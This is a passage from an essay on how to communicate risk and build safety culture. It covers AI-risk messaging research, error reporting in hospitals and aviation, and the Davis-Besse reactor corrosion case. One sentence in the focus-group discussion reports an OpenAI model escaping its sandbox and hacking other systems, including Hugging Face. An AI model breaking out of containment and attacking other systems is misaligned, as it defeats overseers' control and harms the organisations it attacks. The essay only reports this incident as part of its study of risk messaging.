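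The survey also did not compare hope with fear, because all six themes were harms. For jobs and children, messages that stated a risk did better than those that cited a consensus or told an emotional story. The results suggest that fear-based messages work better when people can picture the harm in their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues still want to prevent catastrophe. They hope that public anger about how chatbots affect children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that also guard against larger dangers. They accept that a campaign might produce only age limits for chatbots. It would then have raised engagement with the risk to children but done little about the risk of catastrophe.

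### What a longer warning can do

A talk or a few minutes of reading can change people's minds about catastrophic AI risk more than those rankings might suggest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI that is developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and afterwards 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend and were already very worried. The survey also had no comparison group, and it measured beliefs, not behaviour.

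In a pilot by Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. *Effective AI Outreach* gives the sample size as 100. Asking people whether something has just made them more concerned invites them to say yes, so both figures are probably too high.

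The order of a message may matter as well. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a sequence that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, before turning to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small and too unlike the general public to give reliable numbers, but the sequence makes sense. Trippenbach's team ran its survey in 2025, before that incident could be used in warnings about AI escaping control, so its weak result for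 existential risk may already be out of date.

### The case for hopeful visions of AI

Some writers on AI safety forums want the public to hear more about what could go right, such as cures for diseases, a personal tutor for every pupil and better harvests. They argue that films and books already supply plenty of doom, and that a public that hears nothing else may stop listening or demand rules that block useful systems. They also argue that talented people may prefer building something extraordinary to preventing a disaster. They still want people to warn about catastrophe, but also to describe the benefits that make the effort worthwhile.

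The climate experiments support part of this. Alarming messages spread well but did not lead people to make more effort, and they put off some people who doubted the problem. But hope requires a sense of what one can do as well as a good future to look forward to. A reader who learns that AI could cure Alzheimer's disease still doesn't know what to do about unsafe AI. In the climate studies, hope about one's own ability to act had the strongest link with engagement, while telling people that society could succeed had almost no effect.

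The comparison with climate change also hides a difference between the two risks. Solar panels are both the hopeful vision and the remedy, so enthusiasm for them reduces emissions. The cures and tutors hoped for from AI would come from the same technology that the forum writers consider dangerous. Enthusiasm for them may make people want AI companies to go faster, or trust that clever engineers will sort out the risks. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope*, a paper on climate anxiety, classes the belief that technology will fix things as false hope.

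Another forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, focuses on powerlessness. It argues that stories which motivate people need someone to rescue, and that extinction leaves no survivors and no role to play. The post contrasts the largest AI safety protest with local disputes over data centres, describing meetings so crowded that they had to move outdoors. The contrast is informative, but it is weak evidence against appeals to fear. Residents may be afraid of noise or higher electricity bills, but they are facing a building that their town might be able to stop. High efficacy would explain the crowds just as well as the choice of subject does.

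The post gives weaker evidence for its claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years despite more warnings about extinction. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, but Trippenbach and colleagues' paper, which the foundation's staff helped write, describes concern as holding steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show that the warnings caused it.

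Researchers could test the forum arguments directly by randomly assigning people to read either a warning about AI or a hopeful vision of it, each with or without a concrete step such as writing to their representative. They would then count the letters people sent asking for safer AI, as well as measuring how inspired or worried people felt.

### Voters and engineers

Experiments on the public, however well designed, would be a poor guide to persuading AI engineers. Engineers may be able to run another test, report a fault or argue for delaying a launch, so their personal efficacy could be far higher than that of voters, who can do little about a dangerous model beyond asking someone else to act. Engineers may also have heard the general warning many times. At the Harvard event, the people who already knew most about the subject changed their estimates least.

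Climate research can't fill this gap, because it too has mostly been done on students and the general public. Of the 46 studies Geiger and colleagues pooled, one was about climate activists and two were about environmental educators. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people in the AI safety community are unusual because early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. That may be true, but the community doesn't include the people those warnings may have frightened away.

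There is some advice for more technical readers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) advises people who write them to state risks negatively, because a positive framing may encourage risk-taking. The advice is based on general research about framing, not on tests with AI developers, but it takes no extra effort to follow. A manager who reads that 90 per cent of test runs went well may approve a launch that he would have questioned had he read that one in ten went wrong.

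## Fear of blame and error reporting in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals and airlines can act on mistakes only if they know about them. Nurses and pilots seldom need reminding that a wrong drug or a collision can kill, but they may keep quiet about a mistake because they fear what a manager, a regulator or a prosecutor will do to them. Health services and aviation authorities have tried to get more reports by reducing this fear.

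### Drug errors in eight hospital units

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a team studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer of them. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, the researchers picked eight units at random from two city teaching hospitals, and trained investigators followed them for six months. The investigators reviewed patients' charts and visited the units every day, and also collected confidential written reports. For every 1,000 patient days, they found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors that had harmed a patient or could have.

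Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Units that rated their nurse manager more highly tended to have more recorded errors. The rank correlation with recorded errors was 0.74 both for how well the manager coached staff and for how well people in the unit worked together. The link remained when Edmondson controlled for how ill the patients were.

She proposed that, as with the chemical plant's near-miss reports, the count also reflected how willing people were to report errors. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors in a month and reports 90 per cent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25 per cent. The first ward has 18 errors on record and the second has 10. A hospital director who trusted the records would inspect the first ward and treat the second as a model, even though the second made twice as many errors.

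The interviews supported this explanation. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, observed each unit, talked to its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those of the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. These differences were between wards of the same hospital, so a hospital-wide average would have hidden them.

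The pattern of errors fits the explanation too. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions, which nobody had reason to hide, were no more common in well-led units. Good coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, compared with 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts.

But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also did not claim that the open units made fewer errors. If they had, the errors in the charts should have been rarer in well-led units, but the correlation was, if anything, positive. Her study is good evidence that low error counts can mislead, but it provides no evidence on whether openness protects patients.

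Fear is also only one reason why problems in hospitals go unreported. Anita Tucker, a former manufacturing engineer, later watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with small failures, mostly ones such as missing supplies that nobody would blame on the nurse. Nurses reported only 7 per cent of these failures to anyone who might have been able to fix the cause. They usually found a quick way round the problem and went back to their patients, and a promise not to punish them would not have given them more time.

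### Honest errors, risky choices and recklessness

A hospital could promise never to punish anyone, but few go that far. Most of those that want less blame adopt a just culture instead. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, developed a version that many hospitals use. It sorts conduct into three kinds:

| Conduct | Example on a ward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two vials that look alike. | Support the nurse and store the vials apart. |
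| Risky choice | A nurse skips the barcode scan because the scanner is slow and her colleagues skip it too. | Coach the nurse and replace the scanner. |
| Recklessness | A nurse gives injections while drunk. | Discipline or dismiss the nurse. |

The scheme judges the choice someone made and ignores how much harm followed. If two nurses make the same mistake and pick up the wrong vial, and one notices in time while the other's patient dies, both nurses should get the same response. This is hard to put into practice because a death, unlike a near miss, brings grieving relatives, lawyers and reporters.

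Most of the arguments are about the middle row. A manager can call skipping the scan a sensible shortcut, a bad habit or wilful disregard for patients, and a nurse who cannot predict which it will be has a reason to keep quiet. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, in *Restorative Just Culture*, argue that schemes like this do not settle who decides what behaviour is acceptable, and that people's rank affects whether others see a punishment as fair. People may call a junior nurse careless for doing something they would call efficient in a senior surgeon.

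They favour restorative justice, which some schools and juvenile courts also use. People who use this approach ask who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, rather than how bad the act was and what penalty it deserves. The people hurt can include the nurse who made the error. She still has to explain to the patient's family and her colleagues what happened, and help put things right.

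### What changed at Mersey Care

Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust of about 8,000 staff in the English health service, tried this approach from around 2016. Before that, half of its clinical staff said they felt inhibited about speaking out after something went wrong. Managers often suspended people during an investigation. They meant this as a neutral precaution, but staff saw it as a punishment.

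Over 18 months the trust stopped suspending staff unless it had evidence that they posed a threat. It replaced investigations of suspected offenders with conversations among everyone affected, and removed judgmental language from its personnel policies. Teams now had a review within 72 hours of a serious incident, rather than within five working days. Volunteers became "ambassadors" for the new approach at the trust's many sites.

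Kaur and colleagues compared the trust before and after the change. The financial figures below are annual averages for the two years before and the two years after, adjusted for inflation and for the trust's takeover of other organisations.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units | 66 | 37 |
| Staff requests for face-to-face counselling, per year | 283 | 378 |
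| Salary costs, per year | £157 million | £148 million |
| Total operating costs, per year, with a one-off charge spread out | £216 million | £217 million |

Reports of adverse events also rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues take this as a sign of trust, assuming that the real number of events stayed about the same. They may be right, but they had no independent count of events. The rise also covers years before the change, and if reports were already increasing in 2015, the new approach cannot have started the trend.

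The large fall in cases is partly a direct result of the policy, because freezing suspensions reduces their number whether or not staff feel safer or patients come to less harm. The evaluation includes no measure of harm to patients and no comparison with a similar trust. Two of the five authors worked for Mersey Care. The researchers interviewed mainly executives and managers, although the people who had been afraid to speak worked on the wards.

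The evaluation's best-known figure, a benefit of £2.5 million a year, deserves the least confidence. Kaur and colleagues put the savings at £4 million in salaries and about £1 million in legal and termination costs, and assumed that half of the total was due to the new culture. They could trace only about £160,000 of the salary savings to fewer paid suspensions and less sickness, and the trust's total operating costs did not fall.

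The interviews are more useful for identifying the difficulties. Staff at first distrusted the invitation to speak openly, and middle managers were hard to involve. A case study by NHS England (2021) likewise warns that trust between managers and employees takes time to build, and that leaders have to follow through for the changes to last. The evaluation began as soon as the 18 months were over, so it could not show whether the changes lasted.

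### Reporting a mistake in the air

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the handling of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

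1. A pilot who has, say, strayed from his assigned altitude sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone him for details.
3. They remove his name and send him back the strip of the form that identifies him, with a date stamp as proof that he reported.
4. They add the anonymous account to a public database, and alert the FAA and the industry if it reveals a hazard.
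5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as a radar recording, it can still find that he broke a rule. But he can produce the strip, and the FAA will not fine him or suspend his licence.

The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Pilots who qualify avoid the penalty, but the finding against them stands.

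In 2000, fear of sanctions kept Danish air traffic controllers and pilots from reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an account by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the country's air traffic service, describes the law that parliament passed in 2001. The law protects anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report an incident.

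At Naviair, the supervisor puts a controller's report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. If two aircraft came too close, the investigators collect the radar and voice recordings, interview the controller face to face, and recommend changes within ten weeks. Most of the investigators still work as controllers, which helps their colleagues trust them.

The law also gives both pilots and controllers a reason to report. If a controller's mistake brings two aircraft too close together, the pilots have to report it as well. Their report can't be used against the controller if he has filed his own, but if he hasn't, he has no protection and may face a fine.

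*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark submitted to an international conference, describes the system's results. Reports on flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent compared with the old voluntary system. In 2002 the aviation authority received 3,617 reports in total. About 870 of them concerned air traffic control, including a type of occurrence that nobody had reported before. Many reports described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have ended up on a runway in use, and the authority and the air traffic services acted on the problem.

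Denmark's law reduced the fear of reporting and introduced a penalty for not reporting at the same time. The increase in reports, often cited as proof that removing fear produces candour, could therefore have come from either change. The authority was also judging its own system after only two years. The increase is too large to dismiss, but it is better evidence for combining protection with compulsion than for protection alone.

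### Does removing blame remove accountability?

Removing the threat of punishment seems unlikely to cause more honest errors, although some people worry that it will make staff less careful. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial was already trying to pick up the right one, so a threat gives her no new reason to succeed, but it does give her a reason to hide the mistake. Threats might well deter risky choices, however, such as skipping the barcode scan. A hospital that responds to every shortcut with a friendly conversation may see more shortcuts, and neither the Mersey Care evaluation nor the Danish figures can rule this out.

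Defenders of just culture reply that it still holds people to high standards. In HCPC's *How Mersey Care focused their workplace culture on justice and learning*, Mersey Care itself calls a culture where anything goes "as inexcusable as a blame culture". In Denmark, investigators can give management the name of an air traffic controller whose skills have declined, and he may have to retrain or give up his licence. The purpose is to protect passengers, but a controller who loses his job may still experience this as punishment.

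Confidentiality also has a drawback for the public. Denmark exempts the reports from its freedom of information law, so a passenger cannot use them to find out who nearly caused a collision. The protection does not cover accidents, so most of the passengers who lose this right were unharmed. Many of them would probably accept the loss in exchange for information that may prevent a crash.

Prosecution is harder to reconcile with error reporting than employer discipline is, because a safety manager cannot promise what a public prosecutor will do. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, blamed unwarranted prosecutions for a "don't get caught" culture in which few errors were reported. But immunity cannot remove every reason for silence. In *Drawing the Line*, the psychologist Patrick Hudson notes that people may also keep quiet because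 they don't want to look unprofessional or because those in authority don't want to hear bad news.

Fear of punishment may also make people follow rules when they ought to break them. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026), in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, describe a case study of Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Canada in 1998 after an onboard fire. According to the case study, a rigid, punitive culture discouraged pilots from departing from procedures, even when their judgement favoured a faster landing. The example is imperfect because Canadian investigators concluded that the crew could not have landed safely in time anyway. Even so, a pilot who expects punishment for any deviation may hesitate in an emergency where minutes matter.

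### Fear of retaliation at Boeing

Reporting rules for pilots and controllers do not protect factory engineers from their own managers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered the FAA to convene a panel of outside experts to review the company's safety culture. The panel also examined the FAA's delegation of some certification work to Boeing employees, who may have to tell their employer that an aircraft doesn't meet the rules.

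In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also found that some staff doubted the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had already reorganised the management of the employees who did the FAA's work, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities to put pressure on them. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. They could do so without mentioning a safety report, so an employee would find such retaliation hard to prove. Staff who raise concerns inside AI companies also depend on their employers for their pay and jobs.

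Boeing promised better training and stronger protection for people who speak up, and in 2025 the FAA renewed the company's delegated authority for three years. But that September the agency proposed fines of about $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed someone doing certification work to sign off a 737 MAX he had judged not to meet the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The allegation concerns one aircraft, but the pressure it describes is the kind the panel had warned about. The person under pressure evidently held to his judgement.

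### Programmes that changed behaviour

Beckel and colleagues wrote their review to tell the FAA which programmes can improve a safety culture. They searched research from 2001 to 2025 for programmes that addressed any of ten traits of a good safety culture. They found none that addressed two of the traits, a questioning attitude and careful decision making.

There is little evidence on how to help staff raise concerns without fear. A review of 14 attempts to get health-care teams to speak up found mixed results. Lessons on speaking up often failed to change what people did. Programmes in which leaders took part did better, including some that showed staff a video of senior colleagues saying they wanted to hear concerns. This makes sense if people stay silent because of how they expect their superiors to react, since a course for nurses doesn't change how their superiors react.

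The strongest results came from changing what supervisors did every day. In an experiment that Dov Zohar published in 2002, researchers told equipment maintenance supervisors each week what share of their contact with workers had concerned safety, while the supervisors' own managers stressed that safety came first. Over eight weeks that share rose from 9 to 58 per cent. The proportion of workers wearing earplugs rose from 25 to 73 per cent and was still at that level five months later. Injuries fell in this group and rose in the comparison group. No version of the postcards to coal miners had nearly as large an effect on reported earplug use. The programme relied on some pressure from above, since supervisors knew that someone was counting their safety contacts, but it did not require frightening the workers.

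Union Pacific, an American railway with a history of punishing people for accidents, ran a programme in which workers observed one another and discussed what they saw without blame, committees of workers and managers dealt with the causes of unsafe behaviour, and managers learned to promote safety without discipline. Unsafe acts in the observations fell by 80 per cent, though workers might have gone easy on their colleagues. Derailments, which are hard to overlook, and other incidents in the company's records fell by 81 per cent.

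A similar programme at Amtrak, the passenger railway, failed. Its organisers had kept supervisors and managers off the steering committee, so workers didn't know who was in charge or whom to tell about a problem. The programme also had no measurable goals and no way to hold anyone accountable for unsafe behaviour. Programmes can also do harm. When Swedish construction sites introduced structured meetings to prepare for work, the safety climate got worse there while it improved at comparison sites. This may be because workers thought the real aim was efficiency, though layoffs at some of the sites may also have contributed.

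Beckel and colleagues warn that many of these studies were small, lacked control groups or relied on opinions, and that journals prefer to publish successes. Most of the successful programmes also combined several measures, so the Union Pacific result suggests that less blame can go along with far fewer accidents, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing blame.

### From more reports to fewer accidents

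The case for encouraging reports assumes that they eventually prevent accidents. One of the more direct tests of this took place at two industrial plants in Denmark, where managers began to require reports of near misses and minor injuries as well as serious ones. Supervisors regularly told workers about patterns in the reports, and a safety committee used the reports to plan precautions. At the plant whose leaders were committed to the scheme, reports of minor events rose while injuries that kept people off work became less common. The other plant showed no improvement. Concealment, which has occurred at some American workplaces, probably doesn't explain the decline, because a plant hiding serious injuries would be unlikely to log more minor ones. But with only two plants, the difference between them could have many causes.

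Most hospital studies link a more positive safety culture to fewer errors and adverse events, but they compare units at a single point in time and cannot show what caused what. The review *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* includes a study of 28 units at 20 hospitals, in which units with a less punitive response to error and a greater willingness to report had fewer unintended events. Another review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, found that positive safety attitudes were associated with fewer medication errors in four of six studies. Nurses reported many of these errors themselves, so the counts may depend on their willingness to report, the problem Edmondson identified.

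A 2012 study of hospital nursing teams, described by Beckel and colleagues, measured psychological safety and the priority each team gave to safety. Teams with low psychological safety reported about the same number of errors regardless of that priority. Teams with high psychological safety generally reported more errors, but far fewer if they also put safety first. A plausible explanation is that frightened teams hide so many errors that their reports don't reflect how careful they are, while candid teams' reports do. If so, hospitals that reduce fear will see more of their problems but will still need separate work to fix them.

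This evidence doesn't show how many accidents another hundred reports would prevent. A better test would introduce protected reporting at some air traffic centres a year or two before others and use radar to count how often aircraft came too close together at each centre. Radar, like the pressure loggers at the plant, doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. If reports rose while radar recorded fewer of these incidents, the result would be hard to explain except by more open reporting and safer flying.

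## Nuclear plants and the case for constant concern

More reports make an organisation safer only if someone acts on them. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers recorded signs of a leak for years while acid ate a hole in the lid of the reactor. They filmed the deposits from the leak, wrote reports and discussed the leak with government inspectors. Few of the people who knew this took the danger seriously.

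### A hole in the reactor lid

The lid, or vessel head, is a dome of carbon steel more than six and a half inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles welded into the dome. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid does little harm to hot steel, but dissolved acid can eat through about four inches of carbon steel a year.

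In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways, which sound steel would have prevented. Beside it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, according to the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigation into why nobody had prevented the damage. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, a load it was not designed to carry. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's findings, says that workers found the cavity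 by chance.

The signs had been accumulating since at least 1996:

| Warning sign | What the plant did |
|---|---|
| Boric acid coated the coolers for the air in the reactor building. | Crews cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. After each cleaning, an engineer started the paperwork for the next. |
| Acid and rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors meant to detect leaks. Staff had changed the filters monthly, but now sometimes had to do it daily. | The plant moved the sampling points, brought in large air filters to catch the particles, and persuaded the NRC to relax a rule that could have forced a shutdown. |
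| A laboratory found iron oxide in the filters and suggested it came from "a very small steam leak". | The plant planned a thorough search for the source in 2000, but seems to have made only routine inspections. |
| Acid piled up on the vessel head. By 2000 much of it was red or brown, a sign of rusting steel. | Crews removed some of it, and the plant restarted. |

Staff blamed old leaks from flanges above the head, although they had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leakage in 1998. They also assumed the acid was dry and therefore harmless.

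Staff at Davis-Besse had reason to know how dangerous boric acid could be. In 1998 it had dissolved one nut on a valve there and most of another. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop, including that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion. His last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" The deposits on the plant's own reactor had been red and brown the year before.

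### How a good record weakened attention

Production pressure made it easier to accept the harmless explanation. During the 2000 shutdown, workers removed the head-cleaning equipment after one day, without consulting the engineer in charge of the job, and moved the head back on schedule. A manager told the NRC task force that the schedule had influenced the decision to leave some acid behind. The plant had also postponed, at least 11 times, cutting larger access openings that would have made the head easier to inspect. Between 1991 and 2001, its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123.

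Then the plant's own auditors praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly clean. The auditors had read a report on the cleaning but had not looked at the head or watched the videotapes. On the tapes, members of the inspection team sounded astonished by "mountains" of acid, and their camera got stuck in it.

The NRC's regional office considered Davis-Besse a "good performer" and concentrated on plants with worse records. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed matters related to the leak, but the NRC's running list of issues at the plant included only two entries from them, both favourable to the company. The senior inspector at the site knew about the acid on the reactor head in 2000 but didn't tell his supervisor. He expected the plant to deal with it, partly because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably the year before.

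A good rating can therefore persist because inspectors ask fewer questions of a plant they trust and so find fewer problems. Low error counts in Edmondson's hospital units could mislead in a similar way, and good news about emissions had a comparable effect on readers of climate messages.

Looking at each sign separately also made the danger seem smaller. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the head is badly corroded, and then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely if it is corroded as if it isn't. One sign alone raises the chance to about 0.3 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. All five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243:

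1:999 × 243 = 243:999, or a chance of about 20 per cent

The real signs were not independent, since one leaking flange could have fouled both the coolers and the filters. But the calculation shows why accepting five harmless explanations can be a dangerous mistake, even when each is plausible by itself.

Complacency doesn't explain everything. In 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. By the end of November, inspections had found cracks at every other reactor from the same manufacturer, but Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, argued that it could safely wait until spring. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the company later admitted that the government could prove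 its employees had knowingly made false statements to win the delay. Two men were found guilty of concealing facts and making false statements, and a third was acquitted. At least some people at the plant were therefore worried, but their worry was about having to shut down early.

### Preoccupation with failure and chronic unease

The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe have described how some organisations do dangerous work with few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" include aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. One habit the researchers identified is "preoccupation with failure", which means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system. Such an organisation does not relax after a long run without accidents, because success can tempt people to cut safety margins.

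They tell of a seaman on the American carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the ship stopped flying and sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day the seaman's superiors praised him at a ceremony on deck instead of punishing him for the loss.

In 1997, the psychologist James Reason used the term "chronic unease" for a related idea, wariness about risks. He warned that people "forget to be afraid" when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Rhona Flin's *Enhancing Safety Performance* (2018) also cites a study of major corporate crises, which found that boards tended to ask fewer questions when things were going well.

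To work out what the term meant, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, coded descriptions from the nine articles they could find. They proposed five components, each of which could have helped a manager at Davis-Besse:

- Pessimism is a tendency to expect failures. The manager would assume that the rust came from something important until someone showed otherwise.
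- Propensity to worry is a tendency to react emotionally to possible failure. The manager would feel uncomfortable about restarting with acid still on the head.
- Vigilance is the ability to stay alert to signals over long periods. The twenty-eighth cleaning of the coolers would bother the manager as much as the first.
- Requisite imagination is the ability to picture what might go wrong. The manager would ask what else the acid was touching if it had reached the coolers.
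- Flexible thinking means considering a problem from several angles. If the flanges weren't leaking, the manager would look for another source.

Only the second component of chronic unease necessarily involves feeling afraid. Flin describes pessimism as an attitude to the future rather than an emotion, and the last three components are ways of thinking. Most of chronic unease is therefore concern rather than fear. It also differs from a fear appeal in who feels it and what they can do about it. A plant manager who is uneasy about a leak can order an inspection, so she has the efficacy that Witte's model calls for.

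One person's unease does little good if nobody else hears about it. Someone at Davis-Besse raised a concern about how thoroughly crews had cleaned the reactor head in 2000, but the plant's ombudsman apparently never processed it. Engineers also told the NRC task force that staff didn't always report problems, because the person who reported one often had to fix it on top of a heavy workload. Like the nurses Tucker watched, the staff needed time as well as psychological safety.

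### Ten traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's standards body, published ten traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture in 2012. Nine of them match the traits in the NRC's policy statement, and the tenth is careful decision-making. The last column of the table below shows whether each trait mainly sustains concern about the hazard or removes fear of punishment.

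| Trait | What it asks for | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety. | Sustains concern |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and challenge existing conditions. | Sustains concern |
| Safety communication | Communication keeps the focus on safety. | Sustains concern |
| Leadership accountability | Leaders show their commitment in what they decide and do. | Sustains concern |
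| Decision-making | Decisions that affect safety are systematic and careful. | Sustains concern |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect are normal throughout the organisation. | Removes fear of punishment |
| Continuous learning | People look for ways to learn about safety and use them. | Both |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff find problems promptly, assess them fully and correct them. | Both |
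| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can speak up without fear of retaliation. | Removes fear of punishment |
| Work processes | Planning and control of the work keep it safe. | Neither directly |

Some of these labels are debatable. When leaders stop a reactor because a junior engineer has doubts, they sustain concern and also show that speaking up is safe. Personal accountability could increase fear of punishment if managers take it to mean finding someone to blame. But none of the ten traits requires managers to frighten staff about their jobs or to reassure them that the reactor is safe.

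The failures at Davis-Besse were mostly in the traits that sustain concern. The task force criticised managers for not questioning enough, engineers for weak analysis, and the plant for repeatedly treating symptoms rather than causes. It also found weaknesses in the programme for handling employees' concerns, but it did not name fear of retaliation as a main cause. A no-blame policy alone would probably not have led staff to find the hole, because many people were already discussing the leak openly.

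These traits are easier to list than to create. Davis-Besse badly needed a questioning attitude and careful decision-making, the two traits for which Beckel and colleagues found no programmes. After the discovery, FirstEnergy promised changes to the plant's safety culture. The NRC allowed a restart in 2004 and continued extra inspections until 2009, according to its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. By then it was satisfied that the organisational problems were solved. But the plant had a new vessel head, outside assessors and close supervision at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the change in culture contributed.

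### Seeking gains and preventing losses

The psychologist Tory Higgins's theory of regulatory focus is one explanation of how leaders might encourage concern. Higgins distinguishes a promotion focus, in which people pursue gains and aspirations and are eager not to miss opportunities, from a prevention focus, in which they try to meet their duties and avoid losses and are careful not to make mistakes. The same operator can switch between the two, and may be in a promotion focus while working out a better place for the pressure gauge and in a prevention focus while operating a valve.

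This distinction differs from the one between hope and fear. A pilot going through a checklist is preventing losses without being frightened, and a salesman trying to earn a bonus may be terrified of missing it.

In *A multilevel integration of personality, climate, self-regulation, and performance*, Wallace and Chen (2006) studied 254 employees in 50 work groups and found that a group's safety climate and a worker's conscientiousness both predicted regulatory focus. Regulatory focus in turn helped explain a trade-off between safety and productivity, with prevention focus associated with safer work and promotion focus with higher output. Wallace, Little and Shull (2008) found a similar trade-off in complex tasks, where promotion focus was associated with lower safety and prevention focus with lower production. Running a reactor is among the most complex kinds of industrial work, so these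 findings are a reason for caution about motivating operators mainly with targets and bonuses.

Ronit Kark, Tal Katz-Navon and Marianna Delegach added leadership to the theory in 2015. They compared transformational leaders, who inspire people with a vision and encourage new ideas, with active transactional leaders, who set clear expectations, watch for errors and correct them. They ran an experiment with 107 people, an online study with 99, and a field study of 798 employees and 49 managers.

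Transformational leadership was associated with more safety initiative, such as suggesting improvements, and promotion focus partly explained this link. Active transactional leadership was associated with a stronger prevention focus in all three studies, but prevention focus explained compliance with safety rules in the experiment but not in the online or field studies. The evidence that transformational leaders encourage initiative is therefore more consistent than the evidence that active transactional leaders produce compliance by making people more careful.

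Promotion focus is linked to less safety in one line of research and more safety initiative in the other, probably because the studies measured different behaviour. An eager operator might propose an interlock for the drain valve in the morning and skip the gauge check that night to finish a batch. A leader who wants both participation and compliance may need to inspire people when they are planning improvements and insist on care when they are doing hazardous work.

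### Hindsight, stress and false alarms

Most of this evidence cannot show cause and effect. Workers who follow the rules may come to see themselves as careful people, or a good foreman may produce both the attitude and the behaviour. *Regulatory focus and safety outcomes* (2016), a study of firefighters in New Taipei, collected data twice, six months apart. That helps establish what came first, but it cannot rule out a third cause, such as a better-run fire station.

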